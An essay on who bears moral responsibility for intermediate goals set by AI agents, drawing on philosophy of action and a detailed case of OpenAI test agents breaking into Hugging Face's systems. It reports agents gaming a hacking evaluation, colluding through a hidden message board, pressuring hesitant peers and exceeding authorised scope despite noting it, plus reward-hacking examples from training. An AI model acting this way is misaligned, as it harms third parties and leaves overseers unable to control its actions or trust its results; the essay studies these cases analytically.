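# Who is morally responsible for the intermediate goals an AI system sets itself

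## The question, the people involved and one case

An AI agent is a computer program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks given in ordinary language through actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages and placing orders. Nobody writes out the steps in advance. If someone asks an agent to reduce a company's storage bill without saying which files to delete, the agent sets smaller goals of its own, such as finding the largest folders and checking which ones people still open. The goal a person gives the system is its *assigned goal*. A goal the system adopts because it serves another goal is an *intermediate goal*, which many writers call a "subgoal" or "instrumental goal".

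Most intermediate goals do no harm, and a system that could not form them would be of little use. Occasionally one does cause harm, and it is hard to say who should answer for it. The people behind the system chose to build it, run it and assign its goal, but they did not choose the harmful step. Are they still responsible for the harm?

A common view is that some person or institution must be responsible. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, hold that AI systems are neither legal persons nor moral agents (agents that can be blamed or praised), because they cannot choose to act otherwise than they do. Responsibility must therefore trace back to people and institutions, "unless we are to allow that responsibility can simply evaporate". Ruling out that possibility needs an argument. Nobody is to blame for many of the harms people suffer, such as those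 from floods, and it isn't obvious in advance that a harm at the end of an AI system's chain of goals cannot be like that. But someone may be to blame for a flood below a neglected dam, and telling the two kinds of case apart requires looking at what particular people did beforehand.

Three roles matter here. The *developer* is the person or company that designs and trains the system (older writing uses the term "designer"). The *operator* puts the system to work, gives it access to files, accounts or machines, and sets its tasks. The *user* gives the system an instruction within limits the operator has set. When a bank's customer asks the bank's chatbot to move money, the customer is the user, the bank is the operator, and the developer is the AI company that trained the model. One company can hold several of these roles.

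### Where intermediate goals come from

The plainest source of intermediate goals is planning. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a trip to a conference abroad. The agent works out that it must check whether she needs a visa, that the visa form requires a passport number, and that her mail probably contains a scan of her passport. So it searches her mail. She never asked it to do that, though each step follows sensibly from the one before. An agent can also hand parts of a job to other agents. In a technical report from August 2026, OpenAI describes training its models to launch a small number of "subagents" and divide work among them. A subagent told to find a passport number gets its goal from a machine, and it may have no information about the trip.

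Some intermediate goals come out of training instead. In reinforcement learning, a developer lets a system try things, scores the results automatically, and adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score is a proxy for what the developer wants, so a system can score well without doing what the developer wants. Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes the standard example, a program that learned to steer a racing boat in circles through the same targets, collecting points, and never finished the course. In a newer example, OpenAI had an agent rebuild a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and received a high reward, which made it more likely to look for hidden answers next time. A system trained this way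 has that disposition before any operator or user asks it for anything.

A third party can also supply the goal. Suppose a firm's agent pays suppliers' invoices, and one invoice says that the supplier's bank details have changed and that the payer must update them before paying. The agent adopts "update the bank details" as a step towards "pay the invoice", and the money goes to a thief. The third party can be another AI agent. OpenAI found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them. One agent paused after reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

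An assigned goal and the intermediate goals under it form a *goal hierarchy*, and its *depth* is the number of steps from the assigned goal to the act. In the conference example the steps are the visa question, the passport number and the search of the mailbox, so the depth is three. The count depends on how finely the steps are described, so comparisons between cases only make sense at about the same level of detail. Still, deeper steps tend to be harder to predict. Anyone who asks for a flight can predict that the agent will compare fares, but far fewer people would predict that it will search the mailbox, and that matters a good deal for whether they are to blame for the search.

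### Five meanings of "responsible"

People who argue about whether a company is "responsible" for what its AI system did are often arguing about different things, as a single case of harm can show.

A letting agency runs an AI agent, bought from a developer, to look after its files. A clerk asks it to free up disk space before an upgrade on Monday. The agent looks for large folders that nobody has opened for a year and deletes one. The folder held the agency's move-in photographs, and a tenant disputing her deposit has lost her only proof that the carpet was already stained.

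Porter and colleagues, who build on a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, use a legal test under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The clerk's request, the agent's permission to delete, the lack of a backup and the agent's habit of treating unopened files as unwanted were together enough to produce the loss. Without any one of them, the rest would not have been enough. So the clerk, the agency, the developer and the agent are all causes of the loss. Causal responsibility in this sense is easy to establish and does not imply fault. People still hear blame in the word "cause", so NHS England, which runs the health service in England, advises investigators of accidents to patients to avoid it altogether, in guidance that Porter and colleagues cite.

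*Duties of role* exist before anything goes wrong. The agency has a duty to keep its tenants' records safe, and the developer has a duty to find out what its product does when it has permission to delete files. Porter and colleagues hold that the agent itself has tasks but no duties. They also hold that duties should be assigned fairly, which means each duty should be clear, suited to the context, achievable with the means the person has, and compatible with the person's other duties. For example, a clerk whose job is to supervise an agent that deletes ten thousand files in a minute has a duty she cannot perform.

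*Blameworthiness* means being a fit target of blame, such as resentment or a demand for an apology. A blameworthy person must have failed in a duty, or in the care that others could expect of her, and not merely have caused the loss. A manager who switched off the backups to save a few pounds a month is probably blameworthy. If everyone took sensible precautions and the photographs vanished anyway, there may be no one to blame.

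The tenant can also ask the agency why its agent was able to delete her photographs, and the agency owes her an answer under what is called the *duty to explain oneself*. Porter and colleagues treat being asked for reasons as part of being the author of an event through one's own voluntary choice. An author may still be blameless, since her reasons may be good. But they make the call for reasons depend on what the person could control and foresee, which seems to be the wrong order, because the tenant cannot know what the manager foresaw until the manager has answered. To be useful to her, the duty has to rest on a weaker condition, perhaps only that the agency ran the system and holds the logs.

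*Liability* is a duty, usually a legal one, to pay for or repair a harm. Under the common law of negligence, the tenant would have to show that the agency owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her loss, and that the loss was of a kind the duty covered. Under other branches of the law, a manufacturer can owe compensation for a defective product without having been careless, and an employer can owe it for an employee's wrong. So the agency might have to pay the tenant even if nobody there deserves blame. If she wins her dispute anyway, the manager who switched off the backups is still just as blameworthy but may owe nothing.

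The claim that responsibility always passes back to people is difficult to assess when responsibility means blame. The claim is close to trivial for causal responsibility, since somebody always built the system and switched it on. For liability, it depends largely on what rules a society wants.

### Control and knowledge

Arguments about blame in AI rely mostly on two conditions. Under them, a person is to blame for an outcome only if she had enough control over it (the *control condition*) and knew, or should have known, what might follow (the *knowledge condition*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists both among three conditions common to most analyses of moral responsibility. The third is that the person was free to choose, which excuses people who act under coercion. Porter and colleagues treat that freedom as part of control. For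 them, a person meets the control condition if she could practically have chosen not to be a cause of the outcome.

This reading of control is easy to satisfy, because a developer can nearly always decline to release a system and an operator can nearly always decline to switch it on. If control requires only that, any dispute will usually be about what they knew. A stricter reading would require that somebody could steer or stop the system while it was heading for the harm. Developers and operators of fast, long-running agents will often fail that test. Andreas Matthias's 2004 argument for a "responsibility gap" starts from roughly this problem. A responsibility gap is a case in which blame seems called for but no one meets the conditions for it.

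Under the knowledge condition, what a person should have known depends on what others in her position had already seen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells the case of a programmer who was experimenting with a "worm", a program that copies itself from machine to machine. He released it on the internet and lost control of it when it spread much faster than he had expected. Worms were almost new then, and Friedman, a scholar who discussed the case in 1990, could seriously ask whether the programmer had been negligent, given that the consequences had surprised him. Nobody would accept surprise as an excuse today. Similarly, every public case of an AI system doing harm through an intermediate goal should make the next one harder to excuse.

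### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was both developer and operator, and there was no outside user. Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August. One is OpenAI's technical report. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three worked at OpenAI for six days and went through about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, with heavy help from AI tools. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release; the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. This report uses words such as "wanted"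 and "believed" as shorthand for what these agents wrote in their reasoning and then did.

Laid out as a ladder of goals, with each step serving the one above it, the incident went like this.

1. Pass the test. OpenAI gave each agent a task from ExploitGym, an evaluation of hacking skill. The agent gets a piece of software with a specified flaw, must break in by means of that flaw, and proves it by bringing back a hidden piece of data, the "flag". The instructions allowed only the specified flaw and warned that the agent would fail if it went another way. This was the assigned goal, and the only one on the ladder that a person chose.

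2. Get a passing score by some other route. Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's creators put the share at roughly 30 to 40%, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on such tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They were supposed to work in isolation, but they found a place where they could leave one another messages, and about 1,200 of them came to use this "message board". Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task.

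3. Learn how the scorer worked. The flag alone would have earned them a pass. The agents did not know this. They had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would also check *how* they had obtained the flag, so they set out to learn how the scorer worked in order to fool it.

4. Obtain records held at Hugging Face. Private datasets there might contain earlier attempts at the test, and with them clues about the scorer, or else ready-made solutions.

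5. Enter Hugging Face's systems. Between 11 and 13 July some 700 agents took part. By OpenAI's count they ran their own code on 41 production machines, obtained working credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

The act lies four steps below the assigned goal. The third step and everything below it were based on a mistake, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had found the flag, so the break-in could not have improved any score. An AI system can therefore set itself an intermediate goal that it wrongly treats as useful, and anyone trying to foresee such goals has to foresee the system's errors as well as its aims.

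All three origins of intermediate goals appear in this case. The first is planning and delegation. A single coordinating agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and Wijk and colleagues found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with it. The second is training, as OpenAI later found that it had been rewarding this sort of conduct. In one training task, the agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the page had no way to set it. The agent took full control of the machine, changed the time directly and got its reward. Such probing became more frequent during a training run that fed into the research model. The third is other agents. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. One of them wrote, "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into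 swarm/auxiliary".

The order of events is fairly secure, since OpenAI and the outside investigators agree on its main points. At least some of the agents also clearly recognised that the attack was out of bounds. In the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues quote, one agent noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent called the activity malicious and did not take part. This evidence contradicts Fortune's (2026) early report, in July, that the models may not even have thought of what they were doing as cheating. The investigators checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for awareness that the attack was out of bounds, so they could only estimate how common it was.

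We can only infer why the agents attacked Hugging Face in particular, and the two accounts emphasize different reasons. Wijk and colleagues used AI tools to label the reasons that 100 agents gave when joining at the busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each. Access to the scorer, or information about it, came up for 97 agents, and solutions or records of other attempts for 89. A general interest in shared credentials and infrastructure came up for 66, an assignment from another agent for 25, and helping other agents for 21. When limited to one main motive per agent, the tools labeled it as the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. Greenblatt's (2026) short summary of the joint work, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, also puts the scorer first. OpenAI, by contrast, calls the attempt to look up solutions online a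 primary driver.

The labels may be unreliable, because the investigators had no time to check them closely and the two motives are often hard to tell apart. An agent hunting for records of old attempts, for example, could have wanted them for either purpose. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, did the labelling, and the investigators say they could not rule out that it misled them. The coordinating agent's behaviour is consistent with Hugging Face being only a means to an end. It hoped that the company's machines might also host the test's target programs, and it seemed to lose interest when other agents found no sign of this. But its transcript ends shortly afterwards, and it may have run out of budget.

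The disagreement has some bearing on responsibility because it affects how foreseeable the agents' goal was. Developers have known for a decade that systems in training look for ready-made answers. If the agents went to Hugging Face for those, their goal was familiar and only its scale was new. A campaign to study a scoring check that did not exist would have been much harder to predict.

Before any of this, OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate. For the test, it switched off the safeguards used in its public products to measure the models' full ability, and it gave some agents budgets far beyond those available to customers. It launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of tasks, many of which had no known solution. There had also been warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet when they should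 not have. On 27 June an alarm led staff to an earlier ExploitGym run, in which agents were using a shared internal service to exchange messages and get into the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents' activity knocked the service out on 4 July. OpenAI closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed the cyber evaluations on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

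Nearly all of this history comes from OpenAI itself. The outside investigators had agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards were adequate or how well the company investigated. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from what they published, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. Outsiders have therefore examined the agents' conduct much more closely than the people's, even though any judgement of blame would rest on the people's conduct. The duty to explain oneself could be put into practice through steps that METR has since urged, as The Decoder reports. Companies would log such incidents, and investigations of the most serious ones would establish what "motives" lay behind them and how training and deployment produced those motives, ideally with independent researchers conducting or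 at least reviewing the investigations.

Hugging Face treated blame and liability as separate questions. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was behind it. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said his company strongly believed there had been no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI could still have been careless, and deciding whether it was malicious or careless would not settle who pays. According to the same article, the incident was likely to raise questions about liability.

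Whether anyone at OpenAI met the conditions for blame depends partly on how control is understood. Nobody there was steering the agents between 8 and 13 July, and the company connected its own tests with the break-in only on 20 July. On the strict reading of control, these facts are a serious obstacle to blame. On the reading of Porter and colleagues they hardly matter, because people at OpenAI decided whether to run the test, which safeguards to use, and whether to start again on 7 July. Those decisions also seem to have made a large difference. OpenAI reports that when it later ran the test with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products, the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure fell by a factor of more than a hundred in some trials, though it calls these experiments preliminary.

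Knowledge is the harder condition to judge, because it depends on how one describes what somebody should have foreseen. Nothing in either account suggests that anyone at OpenAI expected a break-in at Hugging Face. But if the danger is described more broadly, as agents in this evaluation leaving the bounds set for them and pooling their efforts, then staff had already watched it happen. Those staff did not lead the response in July, and OpenAI states that neither the message board nor its significance was apparent to the leaders who did. If a company's moral agency reduces to that of its individual members, as Porter and colleagues assume, then perhaps no single member both knew enough to foresee the danger and had the authority to stop the test.

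## Whose goal is an intermediate goal?

One quick argument makes people responsible for everything an AI system sets out to do, without any inquiry into what they controlled or foresaw. The system has no purposes except those that people give it, so whatever it does in pursuit of them, it does on their behalf. In steps:

1. People set an AI system's highest goals, and so own them.
2. An intermediate goal belongs to whoever owns the goal it serves.
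3. Whoever owns a goal answers for its pursuit.

It follows that people are fully responsible for every intermediate goal, however many steps it is from their original request. The traveller asked for the conference trip, so that goal is hers, and so is every step towards it, including the search of her mail.

Popa defends a version of this argument in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. She accepts that AI systems can act without supervision and might even set goals, but holds that these would be subgoals serving higher goals that come from the design. She also grants such systems *minimal agency*, which requires a system to be distinct from its surroundings and to act in them by itself, according to some goal or norm. An animal meets these conditions by trying to survive and reproduce, while an AI system meets them by pursuing a goal that belongs to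 the people who researched, designed and approved it. Popa concludes that only people are responsible, since only they set goals of their own.

On this view, Matthias's responsibility gap comes from a poor description of the machine. Someone who looks only at a learning system's operations will find no person among them and often won't understand them. But if the developer is open about the goal behind the design, people can usually understand it, and anyone can compare the system's behaviour with it. Popa would judge harmful behaviour against the human goals the machine exists to serve and other norms and values it should not undermine.

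Popa tests this on three cases. In the first, a more advanced version of the Mars rover Curiosity learns to explore by itself and falls into a hole. The fall defeats the goal of exploring, so an effective design would include better sensors or a second machine to help. She expects that the rover's team would claim responsibility voluntarily. In the second, a toy robot learns to run around a flat and injures a child. Running around was part of entertaining the child, as its makers intended, but the robot broke a safety norm that they should have designed and tested for. In the third, mental health software concludes that a user is feeling better and recommends nothing further, and the user falls ill again. The software has failed at its task of monitoring, and its developers need to program or train it better.

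These verdicts are sensible, but they depend little on who owns the intermediate goals. The rover never had a goal of entering the hole. The toy hit the child by accident while pursuing the goal of running about, and the collision violates the safety norm no matter whose goal that was. The health software made a mistake. People struggle to say who is responsible when a system takes a harmful step because the step is useful, and none of these systems does that.

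The responsibility Popa describes is also largely a duty to do better. She says that developers may not anticipate the rover's fall the first time but should allow for it in later designs, and she agrees with Matthias that nobody should blame people for what they did not fully control. This is a good argument that people have duties that come with their roles, and perhaps a duty to explain themselves, but it doesn't establish that anyone is blameworthy.

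### Goals that nobody set

Sometimes an AI system's highest goal is one that nobody gave it. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player must collect a coin. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments from 2022 on agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. The agents learned to reach the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, even when they put it directly in front of an agent, the agent ignored it and carried on to the end.

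In CoinRun, the developers wanted an agent that collects coins but got one that runs to the right. The agent runs right even when the coin is somewhere else, so running right isn't an intermediate goal on the way to the coin. It therefore serves no human goal whose owner could also count as its owner. Popa writes that her health software's goal "originates in the programming and training, and is set by designers". The CoinRun agent's goal also originated in training, but the designers did not set it.

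A defender of the argument could claim instead that people always *cause* a system's highest goals. That is true, but it establishes only causal responsibility. A better reply is that developers can influence these goals. When the coin's position varied across training levels, the agents learned to collect it wherever it was. A developer who neglects such an obvious precaution bears some blame, but the blame is for careless training, regardless of who owns the goal.

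CoinRun is a small system and an old result, and a few altered levels are weak evidence of an agent's goals. Ward and colleagues point out that checking every combination of outcomes would be infeasible, so the experiment shows only that the coin was not, by itself, a sufficient reason for the agent's route. The problem is messier with language-model agents, because they have both instructions from a person and dispositions from training. If training has rewarded an agent for searching for hidden answers, and it does so during a task someone has assigned, it is hard to say whether the search serves that person's goal or merely happens alongside it.

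### Willing the end and willing the means

Where a person did set the highest goal, Kant gives a reason to think that the steps under it are hers as well. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, he argues that whoever wills an end also wills, if rational, "the means that are indispensably necessary to it that are in his control". He thinks this follows from what willing is. To will something as one's own effect is already to think of oneself as acting to bring it about, which includes using the means.

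In some cases, an intermediate goal is the assigner's own. If a manager tells an agent to cut the storage bill to zero, knowing that this requires closing the account, she can't later claim that closing the account was the agent's idea.

But most intermediate goals aren't indispensable. The clerk at the letting agency wanted disk space. The agent could have compressed old files or moved them to another drive, so wanting the space did not commit her to deleting the folder of photographs. Philosophers who have refined Kant's principle usually don't make it require one particular means when others would do. Rippon, in *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle*, states a version that does not fault a person for passing over one sufficient means if she takes another that is equally good. Brunero notes that the usual requirement covers only means the person believes to be necessary,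 though Sergio Tenenbaum's theory extends to means that are sufficient or merely contribute. Even a wider theory would hardly require the clerk to free up space in the way the agent chose.

The problem gets worse as plans get longer. If each step of a four-step plan could go three ways, there are 81 routes to the goal. Someone who wills the goal is committed to taking some route, but not to any particular one.

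She also has to know that the means is necessary. In Kant's example, dividing a line into two equal parts requires drawing two arcs from its ends, which only mathematics can teach us. Willing alone implies only that someone who fully wills the result, and knows that the arcs are the only way to achieve it, also wills the arcs. A traveller who doesn't know that a visa form requires her passport number has not willed a search for it, even if the search is necessary.

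A good reply to all this is that people delegate so that they don't have to choose the means. Someone who tells an agent to free up space however it likes has willed that the agent pick a way, and whatever it picks falls under that. This seems right as far as it goes, but she willed that the agent choose, not the particular method it chose. She has to answer for leaving the choice open to this agent with these permissions, and leaving it open may have been reasonable.

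The reply fails altogether if she has ruled the means out. Suppose the clerk also tells the agent not to delete any tenant's records, and it turns out that nothing else will free enough space. She now wants an end and rejects the only means to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality*, a person can resolve such incoherence by intending the means, dropping the end, or ceasing to believe that the means is necessary. Kant also allows that "we can always be rid of the precept if we give up the aim". The principle therefore leaves the clerk to decide whether to give up the ban or the upgrade. An agent that deletes the records makes that decision for her, against her only instruction about deleting them. For the same reason, the principle doesn't support the claim that OpenAI willed the break-in at Hugging Face, since OpenAI's instructions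 had ruled out every route but one. An employer may still be liable when an employee does authorised work in an unauthorised way, but that liability doesn't show that the employer willed the method.

### A robot with a sleeping owner

The idea that subgoals inherit their owner also seems to prove too much, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett's thought experiment in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988) illustrates. He begins with a simpler machine, the coin detector in an American drinks machine, built to accept quarters. Someone installs it in Panama, where a local firm adopts it because it accepts the quarter-balboa, which has the same weight, size and metal as the quarter. The device has not changed internally, but it is now a detector of quarter-balboas, and an American quarter counts as a fake. A machine's purpose can thus come from its operator and no longer from its developer,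 so even where people do set the goals, identifying those people takes some work.

Dennett's opponents, among them Jerry Fodor and John Searle, accept that account of coin detectors. They hold that machines have only *derived* purposes and meanings, borrowed from their makers and users, and that human minds have *original* ones. Dennett offers them a harder case, in which someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century arranges to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. A fixed shelter could not move if somebody decided to build a motorway through it, so she puts the capsule inside a giant robot. She will be unconscious, so the robot must find energy, avoid danger and bargain with other robots by itself. It works out subsidiary goals from its own assessment of its situation and of what will preserve her. Some of these goals may lead to ill-advised projects that last a century. Another robot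 might persuade it to give up protecting her for some other mission.

Dennett's opponents must say that this robot has only derived goals, because its whole purpose comes from the sleeper. Dennett answers that biologists describe us the same way. Richard Dawkins called living things "survival machines" for their genes, which cannot react fast enough to survive on their own. Our ability to plan is part of that machinery. If the robot's goals are merely derived, then ours are too, from our genes. Yet people can learn to disregard what would benefit their genes, as a monk does when he takes a vow of celibacy.

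The obvious objection is that a person planned the robot and nobody planned us. Dennett raises this objection and replies that natural selection can favour a design for a reason without anyone having the reason in mind. It favoured hearts because they pump blood, not because of the sound they make. Dennett (1994), in *Postscript, 1994*, was surprised that philosophers had dismissed or ignored his suggestion as too radical, since the biology behind it isn't controversial. But someone can accept the biology and still deny that our thoughts get their meaning from the process that produced our brains. Another opponent, Fred Dretske, thought a machine couldn't have original meanings when new but could acquire them by learning. Dennett objects that this needs a sharp line between learning and use, and that any such line would be arbitrary. If Dretske was right, the goals that are most plausibly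 a system's own are those it learned in training, such as running to the right in CoinRun.

We can apply the argument about responsibility to a human being without settling that dispute. A burglar breaks a window to get money, he wants the money to live on, and his will to live serves his genes. If whoever owns the final goal also owns the intermediate ones, his genes are responsible for the burglary, which nobody believes. A goal can therefore come from elsewhere and still be a person's own in the sense that matters for blame, and someone isn't responsible for an act merely because it serves their goal.

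The example does not clear the sleeper, though, because she, unlike genes, can be held responsible. When she climbed into the capsule, she knew that the robot would be setting goals for centuries with nobody to stop it. If it tramples a village in 2200, that knowledge may be enough to make her blameworthy. The example also doesn't show whether anyone could sensibly blame the robot. We blame the burglar partly because he could have considered the householder and held back, and a designed agent might not be able to do that.

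### Means and side effects

A strict definition of intention helps distinguish a toy robot that hits a child while running around from an agent that deletes records to make room. According to Ward and colleagues, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent, provided that action were guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would have no reason to start the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway, but he would want the fire just as much if the car were certain to burn anyway. So he intends to get the money, and the loss of the car is a side effect.

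The same test identifies intermediate goals. A robot whose task is to fetch coffee acquires beans, operates the espresso machine and resists being switched off. If any of these steps were certain to happen anyway, the robot could leave it out of its plan, so the robot intends all of them.

The formal definition uses a *structural causal influence model*. This is a diagram of causes and effects that includes the agent's decision, the things the decision can affect, and a number $U$, the *utility*, for how good the result is for the agent. A *policy* $\pi$ is the agent's rule for deciding. The agent intentionally causes the outcomes $O$ if there is a set of outcomes $Y$ that includes $O$, and an alternative policy $\hat{\pi}$, such that

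$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}[U \text{ with } Y \text{ fixed as it would be under } \pi]$$

and no smaller set than $Y$ would do. On the left is the utility the agent expects from its actual policy. On the right is the utility it would expect from the alternative if the outcomes in $Y$ came about anyway. (The full definition also specifies the circumstances in which the outcomes are fixed, which keeps lucky results from counting as intended.)

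Suppose an agent gets 10 points if it clears space on a disk, but it lacks the password it needs. It can search an administrator's mailbox, which loses it 1 point, or do nothing. The search always finds the password, and the disk is then cleared automatically. The search also marks the administrator's new messages as read, so she misses one from her doctor. Searching earns 10 − 1 = 9 points and doing nothing earns 0, so the agent searches. To find out why, we guarantee one outcome at a time and calculate how many points doing nothing would then earn.

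| Guaranteed outcome | Value of doing nothing | At least 9? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has the password | 10 | Yes | Intended means |
| The space is clear | 10 | Yes | Intended end |
| The messages are marked as read | 0 | No | Side effect |

The password and the read messages together also pass the test, but only because of the password. The definition therefore requires the smallest set that passes.

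If the administrator changes the lock on the disk so that the password no longer opens it, searching the mailbox loses 1 point and earns nothing, while doing nothing still scores 0. The agent then leaves the mailbox alone, although nobody has forbidden the search or even mentioned it. If there were another way to reach the disk, the agent might use that instead.

The result depends on what the agent believes. Ward and colleagues borrow the case of Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. Louis loses control of the car from nerves and runs over a pedestrian, who happens to be his uncle. He did not intend that death, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. Similarly, changing the lock makes no difference to an agent that doesn't know about the change, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were seeking a payoff that never existed.

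Ward and colleagues also tried a behavioural version of the test on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. They instructed it to make a user say "banana", adding that the user would do so only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 steered the user towards monkeys and, once the user had said the word, moved on to bananas, as one would expect if "monkey" was an intermediate goal. Another trial shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the change implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Perhaps the extra sentence revealed what the text was about, and GPT-4 hadn't intended to teach him. Or perhaps it shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm, and the first translation was intentional after all. These are a few demonstrations on an old model, and the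 mathematics covers a single decision or a single choice of policy. It doesn't yet extend to a hierarchy in which one agent passes goals to another.

### How much ownership settles

In the password example, the intermediate goal is clearly the system's own in one sense, because the agent searched the mailbox on the basis of its own estimate of the payoffs. The search can also be a person's goal in Popa's sense, because it serves an end that a person set. Both descriptions are true of the same step, and neither establishes who is to blame.

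Even when everyone involved is human, owning a goal is different from being responsible for what happens in its pursuit. Bob did not plan to destroy Alice's car, but he is plainly to blame for it. The legal category of *indirect intent* covers the almost certain side effects of what someone intends, such as the passengers' deaths when a person blows up a plane for the insurance without wishing anyone to die. A person can also own a goal and have no part in its pursuit. If a stranger robs a bank to pay for the hospital that a woman has campaigned for all her life, the hospital is her goal, but she is not responsible for the robbery. The claim that whoever owns a goal is responsible for its pursuit therefore needs at least the condition that the owner started that pursuit. Once we add that condition, we are judging the decision to start it, and who owns the goal makes little difference.

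Ownership still settles some cases. A person who assigns a wrongful goal is to blame for assigning it, and a person who asks for a goal knowing that it can only be reached through a harmful step has willed that step. The assigned goal also gives us a standard for judging whether the system has failed, which helps to show who must put the failure right. But if the harmful step was one of many possible ways to reach the goal, or the instructions ruled it out, knowing who owns the goal does not tell us whom to blame. To work that out, we have to look at what people decided beforehand, such as what the agent would be rewarded for and whose mail it could read. Those decisions may have been careless even though nobody chose the step.

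## Control, foresight and the choice made earlier

Blaming people for what they decided beforehand makes sense only if they had some control over what followed and some idea of what it might be. In 2004, Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that the people who make and run learning machines increasingly have neither. His argument has four premises:

1. A person is justly responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among suitable alternatives.
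2. The operator of an ordinary machine knows from the manual what it will do, and so controls it. If it does something else, the developer is responsible.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules as it works, so neither the operator nor the developer can predict or control everything it does.
4. Society cannot do without learning machines.

Matthias concludes that these machines will do harm for which nobody can justly be held responsible, and that we can't escape the problem by giving them up.

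He illustrates the ordinary case with a candle. Everyone knows how candles behave, so a man who burns his house down with one is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody who lights a candle expects that. He contrasts this with a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower where its cars should wait. One day it leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, costing a lot of money. The developer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but can't predict what the lift will do on a given afternoon. Because the lift learns by trial and error, some errors are part of how it works, and more careful programming would not remove them.

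Matthias describes the loss of control as gradual. A programmer can check every line of a conventional program, but training a neural network produces a large table of numbers that nobody can read directly, so the developer has to test the network to find out what it has learned. If the network keeps learning in use, those tests go out of date. If the machine also moves about by itself, online or in the physical world, its maker may not hear of a fault until long afterwards.

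Agents built on language models fit this account imperfectly, because developers usually fix a model's internal settings before releasing it. But an agent chooses each new goal based on what it has just found, and nobody at the developer knows what it will find in a particular firm's files. A goal five steps down depends on what the agent found at the four steps above it. A deeper goal hierarchy therefore strengthens the third premise, that nobody could predict or control the particular behaviour. It does not affect whether responsibility requires that sort of control, and it does not show that we cannot do without these systems. For many uses we can, as a letting agency can manage without an agent that deletes files.

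Matthias's argument depends more than it seems to on the claim that we can't do without learning machines. In a footnote, he allows that a lift's developer might be responsible for *selling* lifts of this type without warning buyers of the dangers. He sets this aside as a different point and adds that there may have been no safer system to choose. But if there was one, somebody made a choice that we can examine. Another of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no specialist is available. Its programmer deliberately made it err towards false alarms, since missing a cancer is worse. Perhaps nobody is to blame for a particular false alarm, but that is because the programmer foresaw such errors and chose well.

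### Weapons that choose their targets

Sparrow (2007) makes a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots*. He imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI system, that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The aircraft makes no targeting error. Perhaps the system has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Killing the soldiers would then be an intermediate goal that no commander set.

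Sparrow considers who could be responsible for deaths caused by an autonomous weapon. If the programmers disclosed that it might attack the wrong people, responsibility passes to whoever sends it into battle. Even if they didn't, an autonomous system can by its nature make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. A commanding officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that shells will land off target and is responsible if they do, but Sparrow thinks it becomes unfair to blame the officer once a weapon really selects its own targets. He also rejects blaming the machine, because we could not punish it. Since a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, he concludes that using such weapons is unethical. Matthias, by contrast, expects society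 to go on using learning machines and wants morality and law to adapt.

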